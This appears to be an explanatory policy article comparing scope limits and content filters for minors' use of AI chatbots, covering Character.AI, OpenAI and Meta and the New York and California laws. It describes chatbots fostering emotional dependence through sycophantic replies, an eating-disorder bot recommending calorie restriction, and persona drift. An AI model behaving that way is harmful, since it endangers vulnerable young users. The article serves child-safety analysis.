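# Limiting open-ended conversation with AI as a safety measure

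## What is limited, and how this differs from content filtering

Chatbots built on large language models can talk about almost anything for as long as a user likes. Some companies and legislatures now restrict that freedom for certain users, mostly minors. Besides blocking harmful messages, they limit the kind of conversation a chatbot may hold, so a teenager might lose open-ended chat with an invented character but keep help with algebra. Character.AI, where users talk to such characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company said it had received questions about how such chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens*, 2025). A New York law with a similar aim takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

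Character.AI's wording points to the premise behind these measures: a conversation may do harm although no single message in it is objectionable.

### Open-ended and task-bounded conversation

An open-ended conversation is back-and-forth chat with no set task, topic or end point. A task-bounded chatbot is one its makers intend only for a stated purpose, such as homework help or customer service. Dialogue researchers draw a similar line between "open-domain" systems, which can converse on any topic, and "closed-domain" systems, which respond to keywords or intents to complete a specific task. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) quotes that definition but makes the fair criticism that nobody has made clear what "open" means.

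Whether a conversation is open-ended depends on its purpose, not just its topic. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) separates the topic of a conversation from its type, informal or goal-directed. Travel, for example, can come up in idle chat or in booking a flight. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues also use purpose as the test in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024). They list five ways of using a language model, four of which involve a piece of work, such as writing a report together or delegating a marketing campaign. In the other, which they call explorative, the user has no specific task goal. This category includes casual conversation and also creative brainstorming, which few people would want to ban.

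Openness is also different from intimacy. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants in the open-ended condition chose their own topics. Others received a new prompt every day, either personal (what are you most grateful for?) or impersonal (how did historical events shape modern technology?). A chat about gratitude on a set prompt is more intimate than most open-ended chat but also more confined, so a rule that limits either openness or intimacy may not limit the other.

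Two kinds of product offer open-ended conversation. A companion chatbot simulates a friend, partner, confidant or character, either by design or because its users treat it that way. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers on almost any subject. The two overlap, since people use general-purpose assistants for companionship too. For that reason, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology policy for Virginia's legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that policy gains little from separating them.

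### What a scope limit can restrict

A scope limit is a rule about what kind of conversation may take place. It can restrict the topic, the chatbot's role, the length of the chat, the chatbot's memory, or who gets access.

A topic limit can specify which topics are forbidden or which are allowed. A chatbot that may not discuss romance is still open-ended, unlike one that may discuss only algebra.

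Role limits restrict who a chatbot pretends to be, such as a friend, romantic partner or therapist, but can leave the subject matter unrestricted. A chatbot under such a limit may explain what grief is and how long it tends to last, without speaking as if it shares the grief. One option JCOTS presents to Virginia's lawmakers is a default version of every chatbot that produces no romantic or sexual conversation and avoids human-like features such as personal pronouns and simulated empathy.

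Limits on length are the simplest to enforce. A service can cap minutes per day or close a session after a fixed time. Reminders to take a break are weaker because the user can dismiss them.

Memory is whatever the chatbot carries over from earlier conversation, which lets it ask on Tuesday how Monday's exam went. A rule can switch memory off between chats, so that each one starts from nothing, or limit how long the chatbot can use what it has been told. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars the use of personal matters that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours before or in an earlier session.

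The user group determines who the other restrictions apply to. Applying them to minors requires age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The simplest method is to ask for a birth date, and a stricter one is to require an identity document. Age estimation falls between the two. It infers age from a face, behaviour or account data, so it has an error rate.

### How a filter works, and where a scope limit steps in

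A content filter judges individual messages or passages and blocks or changes those it classes as harmful. Before a user's message reaches the chatbot's model, a second program, often a smaller language model trained for this job, receives the message and a list of forbidden categories. It returns the categories that apply and a numerical risk score. The list in *FlexGuard* (2026) is typical: violence and self-harm, illegal behaviour, sexual content, breaches of privacy, harassment, misinformation, and attempts to get round the safety rules.

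The application compares the score with a threshold the operator has set. The filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) supplies only the scores, and the application can then let the message through, block it, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. Choosing among these is as much a business decision as a technical one. If the message goes through, the chatbot's model writes a reply, which a filter can also check. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a filter that rates the user's input and the chatbot's response separately. A refusal usually replaces a reply that fails. *CR4T* (2026) tested rewriting the reply instead, so that a teenager in difficulty gets guidance, but its tests relied on another filter to score safety and involved no real teenagers.

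The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them. Filters do worse in emotional conversations. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three widely used systems on exchanges between therapists and clients and measured recall, the share of harmful content that a filter flags. The best of the three reached 0.34 and the worst 0.03. A model that the researchers trained for the task reached 0.51. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, report that the strongest system in a 2025 test missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and generative AI. These are errors of accuracy, which better training can reduce.

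A scope limit applies before the user types anything. When someone opens an account, the service assigns them to a group, such as under 18. The group determines which characters appear, whether free chat is available, whether the service stores past sessions, and when it ends the current one. If the service offers no romantic characters to a fourteen-year-old, there are no messages to those characters for a filter to score. Engineers apply the same logic, which they call sandboxing, to AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing, sending email or buying things, as well as producing text. A sandboxed agent cannot post to the internet or edit files, so nobody has to judge each post or edit.

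In practice, some limits are easier to distinguish from content filtering than others. Ordinary code can enforce a time cap or an empty memory. Topic and role limits mostly depend on instructions that the language model may fail to follow, or on a classifier that checks whether each message is on topic. Such a classifier works much like a content filter, but it screens messages for their subject, such as homework, rather than for harm.

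### Two invented examples

The first example is invented. A fifteen-year-old who has just changed schools talks every evening to a companion chatbot that plays an older friend. In the first week, she complains about eating lunch alone, and it replies sympathetically. By the second, it mentions her classmates by name, and she tells it things before she tells her mother. In the third week, one of those classmates invites her to a birthday party. She writes that she would rather stay in and talk, and the chatbot replies that she should do whatever feels comfortable and that it is always there for her. After five weeks, she has dropped swimming practice and chats for three hours a night.

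Suppose a content filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. About two thousand messages have passed through it, and none has scored above 0.1. The scores are correct, since each reply is kind and harmless on its own. The harm comes from the replies' cumulative effect, which the filter misses because it scores each message separately.

Ibrahim and colleagues call this type of harm compositional, meaning that each response looks benign but their repetition causes harm. They distinguish it from emergent harm, in which the troubling behaviour appears only after several turns. Some evidence suggests that chatbots do respond as the example supposes. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested companion chatbots with simulated users and found that harm came mostly from supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings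 and beliefs, and seldom from hostile ones. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure how such replies affect people. The concern in the girl's case is emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Researchers measure it by questionnaire; Fang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5.

Giving the filter more of the conversation solves part of the problem. The same line of chat can be innocent or part of grooming depending on what surrounds it, which is why *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from that gaming platform into blocks of fifty lines before labelling them. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) probes the chatbot's internal state across a series of replies, and reports that this method detects harmful dialogue better than ordinary filters. But as Ibrahim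 and colleagues explain, classifying a reply as warm does not show whether it made anyone dependent, because dependence is a fact about the user and the filter has only the text. The girl's transcript could equally have come from someone who gave up swimming because of a bad shoulder and saw her friends every weekend.

A scope limit works without such a diagnosis. Under a role limit, the AI can't act as an older friend. Without memory, it no longer has the classmates' names the next evening, and a thirty-minute cap removes most of the three hours. A ban on the topic of self-harm would have changed nothing, since it never came up. The drawback of scope limits is that the girl with the bad shoulder loses her evening chats as well.

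The second example, also invented, shows the reverse. A school gives its pupils a homework-only chatbot that has no persona or memory and ends each session after forty-five minutes. A thirteen-year-old pastes in a question about energy balance from a health worksheet and asks the chatbot to work it out using her own weight and a target weight, then plan a week of meals to match. The chatbot does the arithmetic correctly and gives her a meal plan with far too little food for a growing child. Every limit has held, because biology homework is within the chatbot's scope, but a filter with a category for disordered eating might have stopped the answer.

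Something close to this has happened. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot whose operators suspended it after users reported that it kept recommending weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. Its narrow purpose attracted the people such advice could hurt most.

A filter misses harm spread thinly over many acceptable messages, and a scope limit misses harm inside the permitted task, so it makes sense to use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends this kind of layering, which it calls "defence-in-depth", although the layers it describes are mainly safety training, filters and monitors. A narrow scope can also make filtering easier. The operator of a maths tutor can block nearly every message about dieting and lose little, but the same threshold on a general-purpose assistant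 would turn away many ordinary users.

Some cases get past both conversation limits and content filters. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents a dozen exchanges chosen because they looked harmless. In one, a child asks whether it is all right to climb on the roof to see the stars better. The question would fit an astronomy project, and it contains nothing for a filter to catch. When a child's intentions were unclear, parents wanted the chatbot to find out what the child had in mind, which depends on how well it answers.

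### When a scope limit reduces harm

A scope limit removes harmful conversations, but it also removes far more harmless ones than a reasonably accurate filter does. It reduces harm on balance only under five conditions.

1. Harm is concentrated in the restricted conversations. If homework help and customer service carry much the same risk as companionship, a limit on companionship moves people around without protecting them.
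2. The service can identify the intended users. Age estimation will pass some minors as adults and treat some adults as minors. There is also circumvention, in which a user gets round a limit while staying on the service, for example with a false age.
3. The chatbot keeps to the limit. Models are subject to persona drift, a gradual departure during a conversation from their trained assistant behaviour. Users drift as well: JCOTS cites a six-month study in which people who began with tasks often slid into something more intimate. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a memo in support of the New York bill, warns that children who move from schoolwork to personal topics are more inclined to trust the answers.
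4. Users do not move to something worse. Displacement, the movement of restricted users to another service, may take them to one with weaker safeguards.
5. The benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided. Some users practise conversation with a chatbot or feel less lonely for a while. Sudden withdrawal can itself hurt: Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, raised this worry about teenagers already attached to its characters, in a statement to the magazine Fortune that appears in Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

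Small failures compound. In an example with invented figures, the conversations to be restricted cause 100 units of harm a year among minors. If the service identifies 80 per cent of the minors, and the chatbot keeps to its limit in 80 per cent of their conversations, the measure prevents 64 units of harm. After subtracting 20 units for harm on other services that some users move to and 30 for lost benefits, the net gain is 14. If identification falls to 60 per cent and nothing else changes, the measure prevents 48 units and does slightly more harm than good.

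Real harms and benefits can't be measured in a common unit, so the evidence addresses the conditions separately. Experiments, simulated conversations and chat records are evidence about where the harm lies, and trials of age checks are evidence about who can be identified. Tests of restricted chatbots show how well they keep to a task. The most direct evidence about displacement and lost benefits comes from services that have already removed open-ended chat.

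## The limits that companies have set

Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta limit under-18s' conversations with their chatbots in different ways. Character.AI ended open-ended chat with characters. OpenAI kept open-ended chat but restricted the role its chatbot may play. Meta removed teenagers' access to its characters but still lets them use a general-purpose assistant.

### Character.AI: ending the conversation

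Before the ban, Character.AI gave teenagers a version with its own language model, designed to filter out sensitive or suggestive content and block prompts that broke the rules, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*. The company also hid or removed characters tied to mature themes, so teenagers had fewer to choose from.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink as the date approached. The change affected about 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE. The company promised a new age-assurance system, but to apply the interim limit it judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot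 access for minors amid safety push*. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reported that the phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then extended to other countries.

The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about the effect of open-ended chat in general. A better filter might have dealt with the content, but only the concern about open-ended chat itself is a reason to end chats that pass every filter. In a statement that The American Bazaar quoted, the company said it did not take the step "lightly" but thought it right, given the questions about how teenagers "do, and should, interact with this new technology".

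This precautionary argument does not depend on knowing how much harm open-ended chat does. Character.AI also had legal reasons to act. Nolan reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children. Several families were also already suing the company.

Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. In Stories, the main replacement for open-ended chat, the user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. This leaves a teenager much less room to bring in her own life than open-ended chat, where she can turn a conversation with a pirate captain into one about her day at school.

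Under-18s can also reread their old chats, EMARKETER reported, although the characters no longer answer. The company said Stories would not reuse sensitive content from those chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025).

Meetali Jain, the lawyer for families suing the company, called the ban a good first step but objected that it left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependence, which affect adults too. The ban ends all at once when a user turns eighteen, so it does nothing for a lonely nineteen-year-old.

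### OpenAI: restricting the role

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the company expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

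OpenAI's central restriction is in the under-18 part of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI already blocked romantic and sexual role-play for this group. Under the updated rules, ChatGPT should also avoid using romantic language, fostering emotional dependence, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. ChatGPT also gives regular cues that it is an AI. Teenagers can change its accent colours and voice, options that OpenAI says make it feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship".

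Some of these rules are easier to check than others. A reviewer can tell that "I missed you today" implies feelings, but encouraging dependence is harder to spot, as the invented fifteen-year-old's chats illustrated. OpenAI has begun publishing tests of its models against standards for under-18s. The areas it names are types of content (self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content) and do not include emotional dependence.

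Teenagers can still ask about most topics, such as the French Revolution, a quarrel with a friend or how to build an app. The exceptions resemble the categories in a content filter. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

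For schoolwork, OpenAI offers Study Mode, which takes students through a problem step by step with guiding questions instead of giving the answer. Teenagers who seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment get a reminder to use Study Mode. They or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. Since teenagers can choose the hours themselves, this is more of a study aid than a safety limit.

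The controls on time are fairly light. ChatGPT shows break reminders, and parents can set Quiet Hours, when their child cannot use it. OpenAI announced no daily cap. Parents can also switch off memory or chat history, according to ConnectSafely. These parental controls work only if a parent links their account to the child's and chooses the settings.

The two companies' rules would affect the invented fifteen-year-old very differently. On Character.AI she would lose her older friend completely. On ChatGPT for Teens she could still describe her lunch hour every evening and get a sympathetic answer, as long as the chatbot did not claim to care about her or discourage her from going to the party. OpenAI's rule addresses the harm if it comes from a simulated relationship, and still allows a great deal of useful conversation. But much of the harm could remain if it comes from the hours spent or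 the habit of confiding in a machine.

### Meta: withdrawing the characters

Meta began with a narrower limit. According to Nolan, Reuters obtained internal documents in 2025 suggesting that the company's guidelines let its chatbot have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had removed them.

In October 2025, teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters that focused on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, not romance, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The two executives promised that parents would soon be able to block individual characters or switch off one-to-one character chats.

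Meta soon went further than that plan. On 23 January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to all its existing characters worldwide. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age prediction technology. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the promised parental controls to apply to that version, an explanation that had little to do with harm. The announcement came a week before a trial in Los Angeles over harms to children from Meta's apps, according to Star Tribune's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. The planned characters for teenagers would again keep to topics like education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026).

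The restriction was still in force in mid-2026. On its help page for parents, Meta states that teenagers "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters". Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, is not supposed to discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic or sexual conversations with them, and it refers them to sources of help when appropriate.

Outside those subjects, the assistant is open-ended. In one of Meta's examples, a teenager asks how to cheer up a friend whose siblings keep ignoring him. But Meta says the assistant is designed to respond to mental health topics by pointing to outside resources rather than chatting. A language model therefore has to determine where the boundary falls between a question about a friend's bad week and one about a teenager's own depression.

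Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can see which topics their child raised in the past seven days, but not the messages. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) adds that the list includes topics on which the assistant declined to answer. Very short prompts, such as "hey, whatsup?", may produce no topic at all. The list is therefore less useful to parents worried about companionship, because idle chat is the most likely to be missing from it. In October 2026 Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. According to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026), parents there can also switch from the default 13+ setting to a stricter one, Limited Content, which narrows the kinds of conversation available.

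Parents can cap a teenager's total time on an app at as little as 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to AIs. In August 2026, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general. The agreement, which needs court approval, would limit under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the limit. Direct messages would be exempt, but Meta did not specify whether a chat with its assistant counts as a direct message.

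The settlement does not ban romantic chatbots. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, regretted this omission from the national deal and said his state had won "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" in a separate court case. Where no law or court order requires the ban, Meta could relax its own rule. The company has a simpler policy for Muse, its personal AI agent, which is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

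### The limits compared

None of the three services is a task-bounded chatbot. OpenAI's Study Mode comes closest, so it has its own column in the table. However, it is a mode within a general-purpose assistant rather than a standalone tool built for one purpose, such as a school tutor.

| | Character.AI for under-18s | ChatGPT for Teens | Study Mode | Meta AI for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
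| **Topic** | Whatever the story or video format allows | Mostly open, with safeguards on sexual content, self-harm, violence and eating disorders | Schoolwork | Mostly open, but no engagement on suicide, eating disorders, romance or sex |
| **Role** | Characters appear in stories and videos but do not chat freely | No romantic language or implied feelings | Tutor that asks guiding questions | Assistant only, no characters |
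| **Length** | No open-ended chat; before the ban, a shrinking cap that began at two hours a day | Break reminders; parents can set Quiet Hours | On by default during Study Hours | Parents can cap time on Meta's social apps |
| **Memory** | Old chats stay readable; Stories does not reuse their sensitive content | Parents can switch it off | No separate rule announced | No limit stated |
| **User group** | Under 18 | Stated age 13 to 17, or estimated under 18 | Same as ChatGPT for Teens | Teenager's birthday on the account, or suspected teenager |

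Memory is the least restricted feature. OpenAI leaves it to parents, and Meta's help page sets no limit on it. New York restricts the reuse of what a minor has disclosed, which goes well beyond either company's policy. Yet memory is one of the easier features to restrict. Companies may keep it because it is also useful for ordinary tasks. For example, an AI tutor can teach better if it remembers which fractions a pupil got wrong last week.

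### Graduated limits

Parents and psychologists have suggested graduated limits on companion chatbots instead of a ban. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight parents and thirteen people with a background in developmental psychology in the months before Character.AI announced its ban. The researchers showed participants excerpts from real chats donated by young Character.AI users and asked where they would set limits. Twelve participants thought romantic chat could be acceptable for minors under some conditions, while six would have ruled it out for everyone under 18. The researchers did not build or test the proposals, or ask teenagers for their views.

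One proposal was to let parents choose from a set of tiers. Participants thought labels such as "Level 1" were useless and wanted five to ten concrete examples for each tier. An early tier might allow flirting and hand-holding, and later ones could gradually allow more mature themes. Many participants thought crushes and flirting were suitable practice for 12- and 13-year-olds, but OpenAI's ban on romantic language would prevent such practice. Nearly everyone agreed that sexually explicit chat was wrong for all minors. One participant imagined her neighbour allowing no access at all while she blocked some things and permitted others.

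Participants also proposed film-style ratings, so that a character from an R-rated horror film would be off limits to a younger teenager. Meta has adopted a similar default setting, which aims to avoid replies that would seem out of place in a film for ages 13 and over, although no ratings board assesses the replies. But ratings grade content, so the invented older friend would pass at the mildest rating.

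Two other ideas address the length of a conversation. A character could time out after a set period and hand the teenager over to a neutral "lobby" character, which would ask how the chat had gone. This would interrupt a three-hour evening of chatting, but one participant imagined the lobby character asking whether the teenager would like to talk to someone else, which could just as easily prolong the evening.

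Participants disliked blunt refusals, which they thought might frustrate teenagers or make them look for the same content elsewhere. They preferred "soft stops" that keep the story going. In one participant's example, the fictional hero Percy Jackson buttons his shirt, remembers his honour and leaves the bedroom. Soft stops are in tension with another of the participants' principles, that a chatbot should keep some emotional distance, because a soft stop works by keeping the teenager immersed in the character.

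The parents and psychologists disagreed about when to involve parents. The parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, and many wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as emergencies. The psychologists looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence, and mostly wanted to alert parents only in a crisis. One psychologist warned that no teenager would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

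Graduated limits are also technically harder to enforce than a ban. Character.AI only needs to know whether a user is under 18, and it can then switch off chat with ordinary code. A service that allows flirting at 13 and kissing at 16 has to place users in narrower age bands or rely on parents to set the tier. Its language model must then stay within that tier's limits for the whole conversation.

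## How laws separate a permitted tool from a restricted companion

Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta can rewrite their limits whenever they choose. Legislators have a harder drafting job because they must describe the conversations they want to restrict in terms that companies can follow and courts can apply, without also banning tools such as algebra tutors.

New York's law is among the strictest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, giving companies 65 days to prepare before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some reports gave other effective dates, but the act's final section and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* both give 1 January.

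### New York's definition and exemptions

A law can define a companion chatbot by what its makers designed it to do. New York already had such a law, in force since November 2025, which requires notifications and safeguards. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group that opposed the new bill. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that it never designed the assistant to do that.

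California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines companion chatbots by capability. The term covers a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations.

S9051B requires neither. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a written or spoken natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes a virtual girlfriend, a school tutor and ChatGPT equally well. Legislators kept this wording from an earlier version of the bill, which used it to define an "advanced chatbot", as a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, shows (CCIA's *S 9051* (2026)).

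The exemptions therefore have to separate tools from companions. The act exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". In both cases the chatbot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The act also exempts systems that businesses use internally, without that condition.

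New York's phrase "unable to respond" is close to a legal definition of a task-bounded chatbot. Language models can produce text on almost any subject, so the standard is hard for them to meet. California's SB 243 has a looser test, exempting a bot "used only for" customer service and similar purposes. If an airline's booking bot writes a sonnet at a customer's request, it is probably still a customer service bot in California, but it may have lost its exemption in New York.

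An operator whose chatbot loses the exemption can still offer it to minors if it has none of the features that the act classes as unsafe.

### The twelve unsafe features

The New York State Senate text lists twelve features, most of which are scope limits, though some are rules that a content filter could enforce.

| Unsafe feature | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Scope limit: role |
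| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Scope limit: role |
| Output framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals | Scope limit: role |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Scope limit: role |
| Any other simulation of companionship, or deceptive feature, that the attorney general adds by regulation | Scope limit: mainly role |
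| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Scope limit: role and topic |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before | Scope limit: memory |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Mixed |
| Output that puts user engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Mixed |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Content rule |
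| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | Content rule |
| Sexually explicit material | Content rule |

Flattery is hard to classify. A filter could score a single message for it, but the concern is months of compliments, since one does little harm. The engagement rule depends on what the operator's system prioritizes, which may not be clear from a transcript.

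The act's list of restrictions does not limit how long a conversation can last. The hypothetical fifteen-year-old's chatbot could no longer play the role of her older friend, claim that it is always there for her, or bring up her classmates by name the next evening. She could still talk to it for three hours a night and get sympathetic answers to whatever she told it. Her parents could not relax any of the rules, because the act does not provide for parental consent.

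New York's prohibitions are also absolute. The law firm Fox Rothschild described the state as set to become the first to prohibit certain companion features for minors outright. A feature is unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. All language models make occasional errors. Suppose a chatbot sends New York teenagers a million replies a day and one in ten thousand is flattering. Courts have yet to decide how to count violations, but if each of those hundred replies counted as one, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day.

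The act forbids unsafe features for any "covered minor", defined as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. It also forbids them for every other user in the state unless the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. An adult who declines the age check should therefore get the restricted chatbot. Operators can take users' word for their age only if they say they are minors. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either avoids government identification or preserves anonymity, and must delete the data immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

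### Three hard cases

A twelve-year-old types four wrong answers in a row, and her AI tutor writes, "You seem frustrated. How are you feeling about fractions?" She has typed only numbers, so the act forbids this as an unprompted question about her emotions. If she had written "I'm so stupid", a sympathetic reply would probably have been lawful because it would have responded directly to her message. The rule depends on who mentions feelings first, although most parents would want a human teacher to notice a child's frustration even if she didn't mention it.

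Other features affect the tutor's manner. "I'm your maths tutor" implies a professional relationship, and "I think you did a great job on that answer", an example from the Business Council's memo, is an opinion. Such sentences are easy to rewrite. For example, "All four steps are correct" gives the pupil the same information as the praise.

The memory rule hurts tutoring more. If a student mentions on Monday that dyslexia makes long word problems hard for her, the tutor can't use that on Tuesday. It could probably still remember which fractions she got wrong, since a wrong answer is hardly "personal to the user", but the act doesn't define that phrase. It also doesn't exempt education. A tutoring company might call its product "research or technical assistance", but that stretches the words, and the tutor would still have to be unable to discuss anything else. The tutor would probably remain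 available but be less warm and remember less about the student.

In a fantasy video game, a blacksmith whose lines come from a language model might tell a fourteen-year-old player that he lost his brother in the war and is glad to see her again. He is a fictional human with emotions, and he implies that they know each other. The act forbids all of this, even if a label says he is AI. A blacksmith with a fixed script would be lawful, because the act's definition covers only generative AI.

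California's SB 243 exempts game characters that keep to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A blacksmith in a game could mourn his own brother, for example, but couldn't talk with the player about the loss of hers. This is a sensible line, since a player who knows she is in a story is in a different position from one who is confiding in a friend. New York's law has no exemption for games, so it treats the two alike. It may cover Character.AI's Stories, the company's replacement for open-ended chat, if a court decides that choosing among plot options counts as using a natural-language interface.

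A general-purpose assistant used for homework falls within the definition, and it has no exemption because it answers questions on almost any topic. Yet the restrictions barely affect homework help. Explaining photosynthesis requires none of the twelve features. Feedback on an essay needs care, since "I prefer your second paragraph" is an opinion, while "Your second paragraph has stronger evidence" is arguably an assessment. If the pupil asks which of two poems the assistant likes better, it can compare them but not state a preference.

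Later that evening she writes about eating lunch alone. The assistant can respond kindly, but it can't ask the next day whether lunch went better. New York's approach works well here because the rules apply to the assistant's behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT is a tool or a companion, or when it changed from one to the other.

Companies have a lot to lose depending on which products these laws cover. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes* that technology firms have been trying to get state chatbot rules worded to exempt some of their key products. In New York, OpenAI will no longer be able to leave teenagers' memory settings to their parents.

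### California's three attempts

SB 243 defines companion chatbots carefully but imposes light duties on their operators, and it does not restrict simulated friendship. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that the minor engage in sexual conduct.

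AB 1064, a much stronger bill, would have banned companies from offering companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that its breadth might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies.

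Newsom's objection has some force. A language model can produce almost anything in some conversation, so a company could hardly prove that harmful output was unforeseeable. New York's "unable to respond" test is similarly absolute, but it is part of an exemption, so a company that fails it has to follow the twelve rules. Failing California's test would have meant turning children away.

Newsom signed a third bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults for under-18s, which only a parent can change:

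- one hour in a single continuous session;
- two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

If the child's account has no linked parent account, the defaults stay in place. The cap would cut the fifteen-year-old's three hours to two, but she could take the two hours almost back to back because the law sets no minimum gap between sessions. A parent who thought the evening chats were helping could lift the cap. New York's law has no time cap, and California's gives parents the final decision about one.

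SB 1119 also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. The item on emotional support addresses emotional dependence more directly than anything in New York's list. SB 1119's list does not include asking a child how she feels, and it covers praise only when it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot tutor can still congratulate a pupil on solving a hard problem.

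Under a "reasonable measures" standard, one stray compliment does not necessarily break the law, but a careless company has more room to argue that it did enough. To address this, California requires independent child-safety audits. Operators of existing chatbots need a first audit by 2029 and another every two years (CalMatters, 2026). Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm. In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act.

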